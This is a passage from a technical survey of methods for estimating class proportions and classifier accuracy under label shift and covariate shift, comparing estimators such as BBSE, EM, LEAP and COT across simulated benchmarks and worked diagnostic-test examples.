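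In *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift*, Rakotomamonjy, Flamary and colleagues (2021) therefore estimate the target proportions first. They sort the target inputs into as many clusters as there are classes, then use optimal transport to find the one-to-one matching between clusters and source classes with the smallest total distance. Each cluster's share of the target inputs is the estimated proportion of its class. This requires the target classes to form separate clusters and the matching to be correct. The method would fail with the harmless virus, because healthy people with sick-looking readings would fall into the wrong cluster.

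If the class-conditional distributions can change without limit, the data don't constrain the classifier's accuracy. Assuming a limit on the change narrows the accuracy to a range. For example, the CDC's ranges for rapid flu tests are a detection rate of 50 to 70% and a false positive rate of up to 2%. If the disease test's rates could fall anywhere in those ranges, the 31% share of positive results at the original clinic would be consistent with any accuracy from 0.69 to 0.87.

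### When the measuring instrument changes

*Disentangling Marginal Capacity from Geometry in Optimal-Transport Label Transfer* shows how badly prior estimators can do outside simulated label shift. Its source data are RNA measurements of cells separated from a tissue, while its target data are measurements of cells still in place in the same kind of tissue. The task is to label each target cell with one of seven types.

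Optimal transport labelled 39.3% of the target cells correctly with the source proportions and 71.8% with the true target proportions. The researchers then tried several estimates of the target proportions and measured how much of this gap each one closed. They ran the same comparison on Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in four visual styles.

| Estimate of the target proportions | Single cells, correct labels | Gap closed, single cells | Gap closed, Office-Home |
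|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 40.9% | 4.7% | 43% |
| BBSE | 45.1% | 17.8% | 29% |
| RLLS | 45.1% | 17.8% | 31% |
| All classes equally common | 55.7% | 50% | 6% |
| Count of nearest-neighbour labels | 61.6% | 69% | 48% |

On the single-cell data, all three label shift methods did worse than assuming that every cell type is equally common. The study attributes this to the change of instrument, which alters the measurements within every cell type and so violates the label shift assumption. The nearest-neighbour result supports this explanation. That method labels each target cell by a vote among similar source cells and counts the labels, without correcting for the vote's errors. If the source error rates had still applied to the target cells, correcting for them should have helped.

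The evidence is not conclusive, because EM also fails when a classifier is poorly calibrated, and BBSE also fails when the classifier's confusion matrix is nearly singular. The study measures how well the estimated proportions help to label cells, not how well they predict a classifier's accuracy. Accuracy estimates could be affected more, because a new instrument also changes the per-class accuracies that the estimated proportions would weight.

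### Comparing several classifiers

Under label shift, BBSE should estimate the same class proportions with any classifier, apart from sampling noise. If two classifiers give clearly different estimates, the label shift assumption is false for at least one of them.

At the clinic with the outbreak among adults, the disease test gives an estimate of 33% sick. Suppose the staff also run the alternative test, which is right for 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy, and works equally well at all ages. Half of its results are positive, so BBSE estimates 50% sick. With 1,000 patients, and 1,000 people from the source population to measure the rates, the two estimates differ by nearly four standard errors if the tests make their mistakes independently, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

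The comparison does not show which estimate is right, and it fails if both classifiers make the same errors, as two networks trained on the same images may when the camera changes. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence than disagreement. It is strongest when the classifiers use different kinds of information, such as an X-ray and a blood sample.

### Testing the fit of the mixture

*Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) describes source and target under label shift as two mixtures of the same ingredients. The ingredients are the class-conditional distributions, and only their amounts differ:

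q(x) = Σ q(y) p(x|y)

If no choice of class proportions reproduces the target inputs, the label shift assumption is false. For example, the unreadable tests made up 10% of results for both the sick and the healthy in the source, so every mixture of the two groups should contain 10%. A clinic where 50% of results are unreadable cannot be a mixture of those two groups.

The check needs a classifier with more distinct outputs than there are classes. The original disease test has two outputs and two classes, so any share of positive results between 2% and 60% fits some proportion of sick patients perfectly. With a network that outputs a continuous range of confidences, the fit can fail in many more ways. It makes sense to test the network's outputs rather than the raw inputs, because a new border around every X-ray would ruin the fit of the images without affecting the predictions.

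The test for a shift that Lipton and colleagues propose can't replace this one, because it takes label shift for granted.

Checking the fit can refute label shift but can't establish it. In the harmless virus example, healthy people produce the readings of sick people, so the target is still a perfect mixture of the two source distributions. BBSE would fit it exactly and estimate an accuracy of 100% when the true accuracy is 60%. With very large samples, even a trivial change within a class will produce a statistically significant misfit, so the size of the misfit matters more than its significance.

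### Labelling a small sample

A few labels from the target can settle a question that no amount of unlabelled data can. For the test that was perfect on the source, either every positive result at the clinic is correct or at most one in five is. Suppose the staff check five positive results at random and find that all five patients are sick. If at most one in five positive results were correct, this would happen less than once in 3,000 tries.

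Staff who don't know what has gone wrong should check samples of both positive and negative results, because an error may be obvious in only one group. In the outbreak among adults, BBSE's estimates imply that 94% of positive results come from sick people, and the true figure is 95%, so checking only positives would make the estimates look sound. Among the negatives, the estimates imply that 17% are sick, but the true figure is 38%. Checking 100 negative results would easily expose that error.

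Measuring the accuracy of every class separately takes many more labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* calculates how many labels a related task needs. The task is to give each input a list of plausible labels, called a prediction set, so that the lists contain the true label for, say, 90% of the members of every class. Each class needs a threshold that determines when its label goes on the list. Without target labels, the right thresholds can differ between two populations that produce identical data, so a rule that works for both must return longer lists than necessary for one of them.

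With labels, finding all K thresholds to within a tolerance ε takes a total number of labels proportional to

K × log K / ε²

and the paper proves that no method with a fixed number of labels per class can improve on this rate. Halving the tolerance quadruples the cost. The factor K is there because every class needs its own sample, and log K is the price of getting all the thresholds right at once. There is also a minimum. For 90% coverage of every class with 95% confidence, the paper's procedure needs at least 57 labels per class with ten classes and 79 with a hundred. With fewer, it puts the label on every list.

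Estimating one accuracy to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes up to about 385 labels. Estimating ten class-wise accuracies with 95% confidence that all ten are within 5 points takes up to about 790 labels per class. For a hundred classes, it takes up to about 1,210 per class, or 121,000 in total. Estimating overall accuracy to within 5 points still takes only up to about 385 labels, however many classes there are.

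Rare classes add to the labeling work because staff can't tell in advance who belongs to them. At a clinic where 2% of patients are sick, staff would have to label about 5,000 random patients to find 100 sick ones. Searching only among the positive results would be quicker, but it would leave out the sick patients the test missed.

Measuring overall accuracy directly therefore takes much less work than verifying label shift class by class. Verifying the assumption makes sense mainly if the clinic plans to rely on it for many later groups of patients, and even then the assumption may fail for one of them.

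## How label shift is simulated, and what such tests can show

To test an accuracy estimator under label shift, researchers need many target populations with known labels and different class proportions. *Tweet Sentiment Quantification* (2020), a study of methods for estimating class proportions, argues that finding 1,000 or more suitable datasets is nearly impossible. Researchers therefore usually create the shifted populations from a single labelled dataset.

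### Resampling class by class

The basic procedure is the same in nearly all of this work:

1. Set aside a pool of labelled examples that neither the classifier nor the estimator has used.
2. Choose the target proportions q(y).
3. Draw a sample of n examples from the pool, taking each class's members at random and in the chosen proportion.
4. Hide the labels from the estimator, then compare its estimate with the classifier's actual accuracy on the sample.

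Researchers do the third step in two ways. Volpi and colleagues make every sample match the chosen proportions. Garg, Wu and colleagues draw a label at random from q(y), then an example with that label, and repeat this n times. Drawing the labels at random adds noise. If researchers draw 100 patients this way and half should be sick, the actual number of sick patients has a standard deviation of 5. Even a perfect count of the sick would differ from the intended 50% by about 4 points on average, so it matters whether researchers score an estimator against the intended proportions or the actual ones.

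### Ways to choose the proportions

Lipton and colleagues define three schemes for simulating label shift. *Knock-out shift* removes a fraction δ of one class from the source and leaves the target unchanged. With ten equally common classes and δ = 0.5, the chosen class falls from 10% of the source to 5.3%, so its true weight is 10/5.3, or about 1.9. At δ = 1 the class disappears from the source, and BBSE can no longer estimate its share of the target.

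*Tweak-one shift* gives one class a share ρ of the target and divides the rest equally among the others. With ten classes, ρ = 0.1 changes nothing, ρ = 0 removes the class and ρ = 1 removes all the others. Lipton and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and averaged over the ten choices of class.

*Dirichlet shift* draws all the proportions at random. Its parameter α, the concentration, controls how unequal they tend to be. These are the averages for ten classes that are equally common in the source:

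| α for each class | Share of the population that changes class | Chance that one class exceeds half | Classes with a share below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71% | 77% | 6.2 |
| 1 | 35% | 2% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 12% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 100 | 4% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

At α = 0.1, a typical target consists mostly of one or two classes. Lipton and colleagues used values of α from 0.001, where a single class makes up nearly the whole target, to 1,000, where the proportions hardly change.

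A *long-tailed* target has a few very common classes and many rare ones. Moreo describes Head2Tail, a calibration method for classifiers trained on nearly balanced data and then used on such a target. Its inventors call this change covariate shift, but Moreo considers label shift a better description. One simple way to build a long tail is to make each class smaller than the one before by a constant factor, with the ratio of the largest class to the smallest as the parameter. With ten classes and a ratio of 100, the largest class has 40% of the examples, the top three have 79%, and the smallest has 0.4%. Test results also depend on which classes are most common, so it makes sense to repeat the test with the classes in different orders.

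Research on prior estimators most often simulates label shift with the *artificial-prevalence protocol*, where "prevalence" means a class's share. *Kernel Density Estimation for Multiclass Quantification* (2024) describes George Forman's original two-class version, which varies the share of positives along a grid, for example from 0 to 100% in steps of 1 percentage point, and draws a fixed number of samples at each step. Forman also varied the class proportions in the training data.

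A grid of class proportions becomes impractical with many classes. *QuaPy* (2021), which presents a software library for estimating class proportions, counts 11 combinations for two classes and 66 for three, in steps of 10 percentage points. For ten classes there are 92,378. Newer versions of the protocol therefore draw the proportions at random, with every possible set equally likely. For two classes, this means drawing the share of positives uniformly between 0 and 1. For more classes, *Regularization-Based Methods for Ordinal Quantification* (2023) uses the Kraemer algorithm. With ten classes, the algorithm amounts to drawing nine random numbers between 0 and 1, sorting them together with 0 and 1, and using the ten gaps between neighbouring values as the shares.

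Drawing ten random numbers and dividing each by their sum produces class proportions that cluster around equal shares. One class would exceed half the population about once in 363,000 draws, compared with once in 51 when the proportions are drawn uniformly. Uniform draws are the same as Dirichlet draws with α = 1, so the second row of the table describes them too.

The *natural-prevalence protocol* draws random samples from the test set without regard to class. *QuaPy* notes that most of these samples have proportions close to those of the test set. For example, if 10% of the people in the test set are sick, then in 95% of samples of 500 people, between about 7% and 13% will be sick. The protocol therefore tests an estimator under label shift only if the test set's class proportions differ from the source's.

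González and colleagues describe another natural approach, which splits data with dates into successive periods, so that the class proportions change as they did in reality. But such datasets are rare and expensive to create, they often yield too few samples for statistically significant conclusions, and the proportions sometimes change only a little.

### How the set-up changes the error

Chance variation between samples causes some error that no estimator can avoid. For the disease test, this error averages about 3 points with samples of 100 patients and 0.3 points with samples of 10,000. Small samples can therefore hide a real difference between two good estimators.

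Estimators that make no correction also do better in tests where the class proportions barely change. Suppose developers measured a diagnostic test's error rates on 1,000 people from the source population, 100 of them sick, and the share of sick people stays at 10%. With samples of 100 patients, BBSE's accuracy estimate is off by about 2.2 percentage points on average, while reusing the source accuracy is off by about 1.7. This may explain why Volpi and colleagues found that reusing the source accuracy often worked best when the proportions had hardly changed.

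A rare class may have too few examples to fill the test samples. The dataset pageblocks.5, which both Volpi and colleagues and Moreo use, has 5,473 examples, of which 2.1% are positive. With 30% of the data set aside for testing, the test pool contains about 34 positives. If the proportion of positives is drawn uniformly, more than 34 are needed in about two thirds of samples of 100, the size that Volpi and colleagues use, and in 86% of samples of 250, the size that Moreo uses. These samples have to include some positives more than once. A sample of 250 with 90% positives would contain each one between six and seven times on average.

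Drawing with replacement makes any proportions possible, but it adds no new information about the rare class. If a classifier detects 60% of positives in general, its detection rate on a pool of 34 positives has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Every sample draws its positives from the same 34, so averaging over 1,000 samples does not remove this source of error. The average error can look very precise and still depend heavily on which few positives are in the pool.

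To avoid repeated examples, researchers can limit either the sample size or the range of proportions. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) uses samples small enough to draw without replacement from its antibody and review data, with ten test sets for each proportion. *Multi-Label Quantification* (2022) limits the range of proportions for each class to what the available positives allow. González and colleagues had 9.7 million product reviews, so they could draw samples of 500 without repeating examples.

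The size of the simulated shift also depends on the class proportions in the source. Moreo points out that if half the source is positive, the target share can't differ from the source share by more than 50 percentage points. When target shares are drawn uniformly, the average difference is 25 points if half the source is positive, 41 points if 10% is, and 48 points if 2.1% is. The same protocol is therefore much harder on a skewed dataset than on a balanced one. When researchers plot error against the size of the shift, the largest shifts come only from skewed datasets, so part of any rise in error may be due to the change of datasets.

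González and colleagues also varied the source, from 2% to 98% positive. Adjusted classify and count, the two-class form of BBSE, occasionally made very large errors, and these came from the most skewed sources. The method divides by the difference between the true and false positive rates, and in 46 of its 100 worst cases that difference was less than 0.05. Without such extreme cases, its average error would have been close to that of several better methods. The problem would hardly have appeared in a study that used only balanced sources.

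Some estimators can also train on samples generated by the test protocol. The full difference-of-confidences method learns from shifted validation samples, which Moreo generated with the same uniform draws as the test samples. In real use, nobody knows which class proportions to train on. Moreo could not do the same in tests of covariate shift, because generating the training samples would have required target labels.

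### A ranking that depends on the range

The range of proportions can decide which estimator wins. Take average confidence and COT on the disease test, with COT assuming the source share of 10% sick. Suppose that the samples are so large that chance plays no role, and that the share of sick patients is drawn uniformly from a given range. The mean absolute errors, in percentage points, are:

| Share of sick patients | Average confidence | COT |
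|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10% | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| 0 to 50% | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| 0 to 100% | 11.1 | 1.5 |

Average confidence is clearly better if the disease never affects more than 10% of patients, but COT looks better by a factor of seven if the researchers draw prevalence from the full range. The ranking changes when the upper end of the range is about 31%.

COT's low error over the full range is also misleading. Its assumption about the proportions is false in practically every sample, and it does well because of the coincidence seen at the outbreak clinic, which for this test occurs whenever the share of sick patients is above about 12%. Each additional percentage point of sick patients raises the true error by 0.38 points and COT's estimate by 0.42, since COT wrongly counts the new positive results as false positives. The two would not necessarily rise so closely together for a test with different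 rates. BBSE with the correct rates would have no error in any row.

### Label shift by construction

The protocol draws examples at random within each class from a pool that comes from the same population as the source. Every simulated target therefore has the same class-conditional distributions as the source, apart from chance variation. González and colleagues and Volpi and colleagues both point out that this creates exactly the conditions that define label shift.

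Tests on simulated label shift measure how well an estimator works when its assumption is true. They can expose noise from small samples, poor calibration, or a nearly singular confusion matrix. No matter how many samples researchers draw, these tests cannot show whether label shift is a reasonable assumption for a particular hospital.

To simulate the clinic's outbreak, researchers would draw sick people from the source until they made up half the sample. Half of these sick people would be children, as in the source, so the test would still detect 60% of them. In this simulation, BBSE's only error would be due to chance. At the clinic, most of the sick were adults, and BBSE's accuracy estimate was 17 points too high.

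Other protocols change the inputs deliberately. González and colleagues mixed book reviews with electronics reviews, varying the share of books from 0 to 100% in both source and target. They combined these mixes with shares of positive reviews of 25%, 50% and 75%, which gave 544,500 test samples per method. The ranking of the prior estimators changed. Moreo moved from one collection of reviews to another in 100 steps. These tests show how methods handle the changes the researchers chose, but a new machine or a new strain of a disease may alter the inputs in other ways.

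### RLSbench: natural changes with simulated proportions

*RLSbench* combines the two kinds of test. It starts with 56 pairs of source and target, drawn from 14 datasets of images, text and tables. In most pairs, the inputs differ for a practical reason. For example, the target may consist of tumour slides from another hospital, satellite photographs from later years, or drawings of objects that the source shows in photographs. Some targets are held-out parts of the source, for comparison under strict label shift.

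The class proportions differ little in the original pairs, so the researchers resampled each target. They drew its new proportions from a Dirichlet distribution centred on the original ones, at four levels of severity, and also kept a version without resampling. With two random seeds for each of the five settings, this made 560 pairs. They did not change the source proportions, reasoning that developers can often choose their training data but have little control over the target.

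In *RLSbench*, α is the total concentration, divided among the classes according to their original shares, so its values are not comparable with those of Lipton and colleagues. With ten equal classes, the mildest setting, α = 10, gives each class a concentration of 1, which is the same as drawing uniformly from all possible proportions. This moves 35% of the population between classes on average, and the most severe setting, α = 0.5, moves 79%. Yet *RLSbench* describes the shift at α = 10 as absent or very small. Either the mildest simulated shift is larger than that description suggests, or the experiments scaled α differently from the printed formula. With two equal classes, α = 10 would move only 12%.

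The benchmark compared three ways to estimate the target proportions: RLLS, EM, and averaging the classifier's outputs. The method with the lowest error depended on how severe the shift was, for images, text and tables alike. One would expect this if the corrections made by RLLS and EM add some error of their own, and so help only when the proportions have changed enough.

The researchers also adapted the classifiers using the estimated proportions, mostly from RLLS. Adaptation usually improved accuracy substantially under the more severe shifts, even though the label shift assumption was false for most pairs. When the proportions had barely changed, it made little difference for some training methods and slightly reduced accuracy for others.

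How accurate the proportion estimates were also depended on how the classifier had been trained. On images, RLLS generally gave better estimates with classifiers adapted to the new kind of input using unlabelled target data. On tabular data, this was true only under severe shifts, and on text, the estimates were slightly better with classifiers trained on source data alone.

These results are encouraging for prior estimation outside strict label shift, but they apply only indirectly to accuracy estimates. *RLSbench* evaluates the estimated class proportions and the accuracy of adapted classifiers, but not predictions of an unchanged classifier's accuracy, which also depend on its accuracy on each class in the source data.

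The two changes in *RLSbench* are also independent of each other, because the researchers drew the new proportions at random after choosing the target. In reality the changes may be linked. The paper gives the example of COVID-19, where treatment, the ages of the infected and the virus all changed along with the share of positive cases. The researchers advise taking performance on any benchmark "with a grain of salt". They also say it is an open mathematical problem how these estimators behave when the label shift assumption is false.

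### Are uniform draws a good stress test?

The main argument for uniform draws is that nobody knows the future proportions. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), which describes a competition for prior estimators, says the aim is to test robustness to proportions that may be very different from those in training. An estimator that works only near the source proportions is of little use in an outbreak, and natural data may not include an outbreak that would reveal this weakness. Uniform draws also let researchers generate as many samples as they want and test every method on the same ones. *Tweet Sentiment Quantification* used the protocol to repeat an earlier comparison with 5,775 times as many experiments as the original.

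Critics object that many of the resulting proportions are implausible. A disease that usually affects 2% of patients is unlikely to affect 90% next month, but uniform draws are as likely to produce a share between 85% and 95% as one between 0 and 10%. The average error then mostly describes situations that are unlikely to arise, and the table for average confidence and COT shows that relying on it can lead to choosing the wrong estimator.

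With many classes, uniform draws have the opposite weakness, because they rarely produce an extreme target. With 100 classes, the average share is 1%, and the chance that any class exceeds 20% is about 1 in 40 million. A realistic long tail, in which one class has 40% of the examples, would practically never appear, so anyone who expects such a target has to test it separately.

Both objections concern the average more than the draws. A stress test should include unlikely conditions, but its average result is not a forecast. Volpi and colleagues and Moreo also plot the error against the size of the shift, which is more useful than a single number. A hospital that expects between 2% and 20% of its patients to be sick can then choose an estimator by its error in that range, and use the rest of the curve to see how the error would change if that expectation were wrong.

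## Which estimator does better under which shift?

A hospital choosing an estimator from such a curve also needs to know what kind of shift to expect, because the ranking depends on it. Moreo tested the same estimators under simulated label shift and simulated covariate shift. LEAP solves linear equations for the target's confusion matrix, and there were three main alternatives to it. Average thresholded confidence ("thresholding" below) sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source inputs above it equals the source accuracy, then uses the share of target inputs above it as the estimate. Difference of confidences uses many labelled validation samples to fit a regression that predicts the change in accuracy from the change in average confidence. The baseline reuses the source accuracy.

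### Label shift: ten tabular datasets

The label shift tests used ten two-class datasets with 1,473 to 5,473 examples each. For each dataset and classifier, Moreo drew 100 samples of 250 examples and chose every sample's share of positives at random between 0 and 1. With logistic regression on the cmc.3 data, for instance, the baseline was off by 17.8 percentage points on average, thresholding by 14.9, difference of confidences by 7.4 and LEAP by 7.6. These are the mean errors over all ten datasets:

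| Classifier | Baseline | Thresholding | Difference of confidences | LEAP | EM, group by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 11.6 | 7.3 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| Naive Bayes | 10.8 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 24.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 13.6 | 12.9 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 12.1 |
| Neural network | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 11.9 |
| All four | 11.3 | 7.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 13.9 |

LEAP ranked first, and its lead over difference of confidences was statistically significant, but their mean errors differed by only 0.1 points. LEAP had the lower error in 23 of the 40 combinations of dataset and classifier, and difference of confidences did in 16.

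Much of LEAP's error comes from one combination, naive Bayes on the yeast data, where its accuracy estimate was off by 32.5 points. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier known for poorly calibrated probabilities, was right only 30% of the time there, apparently because it labelled nearly everything positive. The accuracy of a classifier that labels everything positive equals the share of positives, so any error in the estimated share becomes an equally large error in the accuracy estimate. Without this combination, the mean error would be 4.0 points for LEAP and 4.4 for difference of confidences.

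Thresholding did worst with the nearest-neighbour classifier. It took a vote among ten neighbours, so its confidence had only six possible values, and no threshold could match the source accuracy closely.

Correcting for label shift did not always help. On one nearly balanced wine dataset, the error in estimating logistic regression's accuracy was 2.1 points for the baseline and 2.2 for LEAP. The classifier was probably about equally accurate on both classes, in which case a change in class proportions would hardly affect its overall accuracy.

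### Covariate shift: three collections of reviews

To test covariate shift, Moreo trained three language models (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The reviews were long film reviews by users on IMDb, short ones by critics on Rotten Tomatoes, and reviews of businesses on Yelp. Moreo used each collection as the source, with each of the others as its target. Across the 100 test samples, the mix changed step by step from all source reviews to all target reviews. Half the reviews in every collection were positive, so the class proportions varied only by chance.

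Each mean in the table covers three models and two targets. The last column comes from averaging the model's probabilities separately over its positive and negative predictions, which gives the same result as plain average confidence.

| Source | Baseline | Thresholding | Difference of confidences | LEAP | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 2.5 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
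| IMDb | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Yelp | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| All | 5.0 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 4.2 |

Difference of confidences, thresholding and average confidence did best, with no significant difference between them. LEAP was no better than the baseline.

The Rotten Tomatoes row is a weak test of how estimators handle a change in accuracy, because models trained on those reviews were almost as accurate on the other two collections, or slightly more so. Chance alone would make a sample's accuracy differ from its expected value by about 2 points, which left little room to improve on the baseline. Models trained on Yelp lost 10 to 20 points on film reviews, and the estimators differed much more there. Even so, difference of confidences removed less than half of the baseline's error. Moreo notes that no method fully compensated for the larger shifts.

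### Why LEAP falls back on the source accuracy

Suppose a classifier is right for 90% of positive reviews and 90% of negative ones, half the reviews are positive, and the classifier has a confidence of 0.9 in every label. On a new kind of review its accuracy falls to 0.85, while its confidence and the share of positives stay the same. The estimates depend on which errors have become more common:

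| What goes wrong on the new reviews | True accuracy | BBSE | LEAP, given the true share | COT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of positives missed, instead of 10% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 20% of negatives labelled positive, instead of 10% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 15% errors in each class | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

BBSE always returns the source accuracy because it gives both classes an accuracy of 90%. Its estimate of the share of positives may change, but the weighted average is still 90%. LEAP's usual prior estimator, KDEy, also assumes label shift, and the classes in the review data were balanced. This probably explains why LEAP's errors were so close to the baseline's.

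Moreo tried to adapt LEAP to covariate shift by replacing KDEy with the average of the model's probabilities, which estimates class proportions well under that kind of shift, but LEAP's mean error rose from 4.9 to 6.3 points. The first row of the table suggests why. When the classifier misses more positives, it labels only 45% of reviews positive. LEAP is given the true share of 50% but still assumes that the classifier finds 90% of the positives, which would account for all of the 45%. LEAP therefore estimates that there are no false positives and raises its accuracy estimate to 0.95. A better estimate of the class proportions can thus make the accuracy estimate worse if the error rates are out of date.

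A model may also become less confident on unfamiliar reviews. Thresholding and difference of confidences can use this drop as a sign that accuracy has fallen, but LEAP uses the target outputs only to estimate the class proportions and count the predicted labels.

### Why difference of confidences works under both shifts

Moreo fit a different regression for each kind of shift. For the label shift tests, the validation samples had randomly chosen class proportions, like the test samples. For the covariate shift tests, they were plain random samples from the source.

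The disease test shows how much this choice matters. Each additional percentage point of sick patients lowers the test's average confidence by 0.109 points and its accuracy by 0.38 points. A regression on samples with varying shares of sick people learns the ratio, which is 3.5. At the outbreak clinic, average confidence is 0.0435 below its source value, so the estimate is

0.942 − 3.5 × 0.0435 = 0.79

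This is exactly right, and in large samples it would be for any share of sick patients. With two classes under label shift, average confidence and accuracy both change linearly with that share, so average confidence determines accuracy unless the classifier has the same average confidence on both classes but is more accurate on one. Difference of confidences is then another form of prior correction, without the class proportions as an output.

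If the regression is fitted on plain random samples and the classifier is calibrated, the fitted ratio is about 1, because inputs with a confidence one point higher are one point more likely to be right. The estimate for the clinic becomes 0.942 − 0.0435 = 0.899, the same as plain average confidence. This would be correct under covariate shift. The regression can also partly correct for overconfidence or underconfidence.

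Choosing the validation samples therefore means choosing an assumption about the shift, and in Moreo's tests the choice suited the shift each time. Moreo acknowledges that this may have given the method an advantage, but still considers the results a reason to study it further. A hospital that doesn't know which kind of shift it faces would have no such basis for choosing between 0.79 and 0.899.

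With three or more classes, many sets of proportions can produce the same average confidence, so the regression can't be exact in general. It can still work well in practice. In the multiclass tests by Volpi and colleagues, difference of confidences was almost always the best of the methods LEAP was compared with.

### Good proportions, poor accuracy estimates

EM estimated class proportions well under label shift. With nearest neighbours, its estimates of those proportions were off by 5.5 points on average over the ten datasets, compared with 20.5 for counting predictions. Yet its accuracy estimates were the only ones significantly worse than the baseline. On semeion, a dataset of handwritten digits, EM estimated the share of positives to within 1.2 points, but its estimate of the nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy was off by 31.7 points.

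To estimate accuracy, Moreo ran EM separately on the inputs the classifier labelled positive and those it labelled negative, as in the proof with oracles, instead of using the overall proportions. Within each group, the classifier's outputs carry less information about the true classes.

Small calibration errors also matter far more within a group. Suppose the disease test gives a probability of 0.95 for "healthy" after a negative result, instead of the correct 0.957, but is still calibrated after a positive one. EM then estimates that 57% of all the clinic's patients are sick, which is 7 points too high. Weighting the class-wise accuracies by this estimate gives an estimated accuracy of 0.765, close to the true 0.79.

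If EM is applied only to the patients who tested negative, its estimate of the share who are sick reaches 100% after enough rounds. In the source, 4.3% of this group were sick, but the test gives each of them a 5% chance of being sick. Each result therefore counts as slight evidence that the share has risen, and no result in the group counts as evidence against it. Once the estimate reaches 100%, every negative result counts as wrong, and the accuracy estimate falls to 0.24.

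This may be what happened with BERT in the covariate shift tests. When IMDb or Rotten Tomatoes was the source, BERT's accuracy was about 70 to 75%, and EM's estimates of it were off by 69 to 72 points. Those estimates must have been close to zero, as one would expect if BERT was underconfident. Bias-corrected temperature scaling reduced the errors to between 7 and 13 points.

Other estimators of class proportions also did worse when applied group by group. KDEy had a mean error of about 10 points under label shift when Moreo used it this way, but only 4.7 as part of LEAP, which uses the overall proportions. The poor results for EM are therefore mainly evidence against splitting the inputs into groups, and we can't infer from them how well EM's overall proportions would work as weights for the class-wise accuracies.

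### When proportions and inputs change together

González and colleagues tested class-prior estimators on both kinds of change, separately and combined. They trained logistic regression on 5,000 Amazon reviews of books and electronics, half of them positive, and applied it to samples of 500. Some of the mean errors in the estimated share of positives are shown below, in percentage points. "Half" or "all" is the share of the product mix that moved from electronics to books.

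| Product mix that moved | Positives in the target | Counting predictions | Averaging probabilities | BBSE | Soft BBSE | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| None | 75% | 6.8 | 9.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Half | 50% | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Half | 75% | 9.3 | 11.3 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| All | 50% | 10.7 | 6.5 | 14.7 | 10.9 | 20.0 |
| All | 75% | 23.1 | 21.3 | 22.5 | 19.0 | 23.6 |

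The corrections for label shift added only 1 or 2 points of error compared with averaging probabilities when half the mix moved and the share of positives stayed at 50%, and they removed about 8 points when the share of positives also rose to 75%. They were therefore worth using even though the label shift assumption was false.

When a classifier trained on electronics reviews was tested entirely on book reviews, no method worked well if the share of positives also rose to 75%. If the share fell to 25%, counting predictions was off by only 2.9 points and soft BBSE by 4.4. If it stayed at 50%, EM was the worst estimator. But when a classifier trained on books was applied to electronics with 75% positives, BBSE's error was only 5.3 points.

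Moreo found a similar reversal when estimating class proportions rather than accuracy. The methods that did best under covariate shift were among the worst under label shift, and vice versa.

### The missing comparison with COT

Moreo's study did not include COT. Volpi and colleagues considered the original method unsuitable for label shift, so they tested only their own version, which uses KDEy's proportions. They ran it on the same label shifts as LEAP, including the version of LEAP that uses BBSE's proportions. With logistic regression, their version of COT was among the weaker of the methods they compared with LEAP. So was average confidence, which they first recalibrated for the target with LasCal, a calibration method designed for label shift.

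Such a comparison tests the transport step but not COT's assumption about the class proportions. It also leaves out EM. A direct test would run the original COT alongside BBSE, EM and LEAP, on the same classifiers and the same samples, under four conditions:

| | Same class proportions | New class proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Same inputs within each class | No shift | Label shift, as BBSE assumes |
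| New inputs within each class | COT's assumption holds | Neither assumption holds |

Moreo's experiments already include data for two of these conditions. The tabular samples have new proportions and unchanged classes, while the reviews have new inputs and balanced classes. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* describes covariate shift as COT's main target, so the reviews would be a fair test of it. The earlier example suggests that COT would do well on the reviews if the new errors fell mainly on one class. If the errors fell equally on both, the mix of predicted labels would stay the same, and COT would miss the errors unless the model also became less confident.

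COT should do badly under label shift when the classifier is accurate. If the source has equal shares of two classes and one class's share of the target is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, COT's accuracy estimate for a perfect, fully confident classifier would be off by 25 percentage points on average, while BBSE's would be exact. With a less accurate classifier, COT's errors could partly cancel, as they did at the outbreak clinic.

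For the condition in which neither assumption holds, researchers could resample the target reviews so that the share of positives changes along with the kind of review. Difference of confidences should use the same regression in all four conditions, so that it contains no information about which shift is being tested. The proportions estimated by EM should be used both to update the probabilities and to weight the class-wise accuracies. The results should also show whether each estimate is too high or too low, because Moreo's mean absolute errors don't show which methods would overestimate a failing classifier's accuracy.
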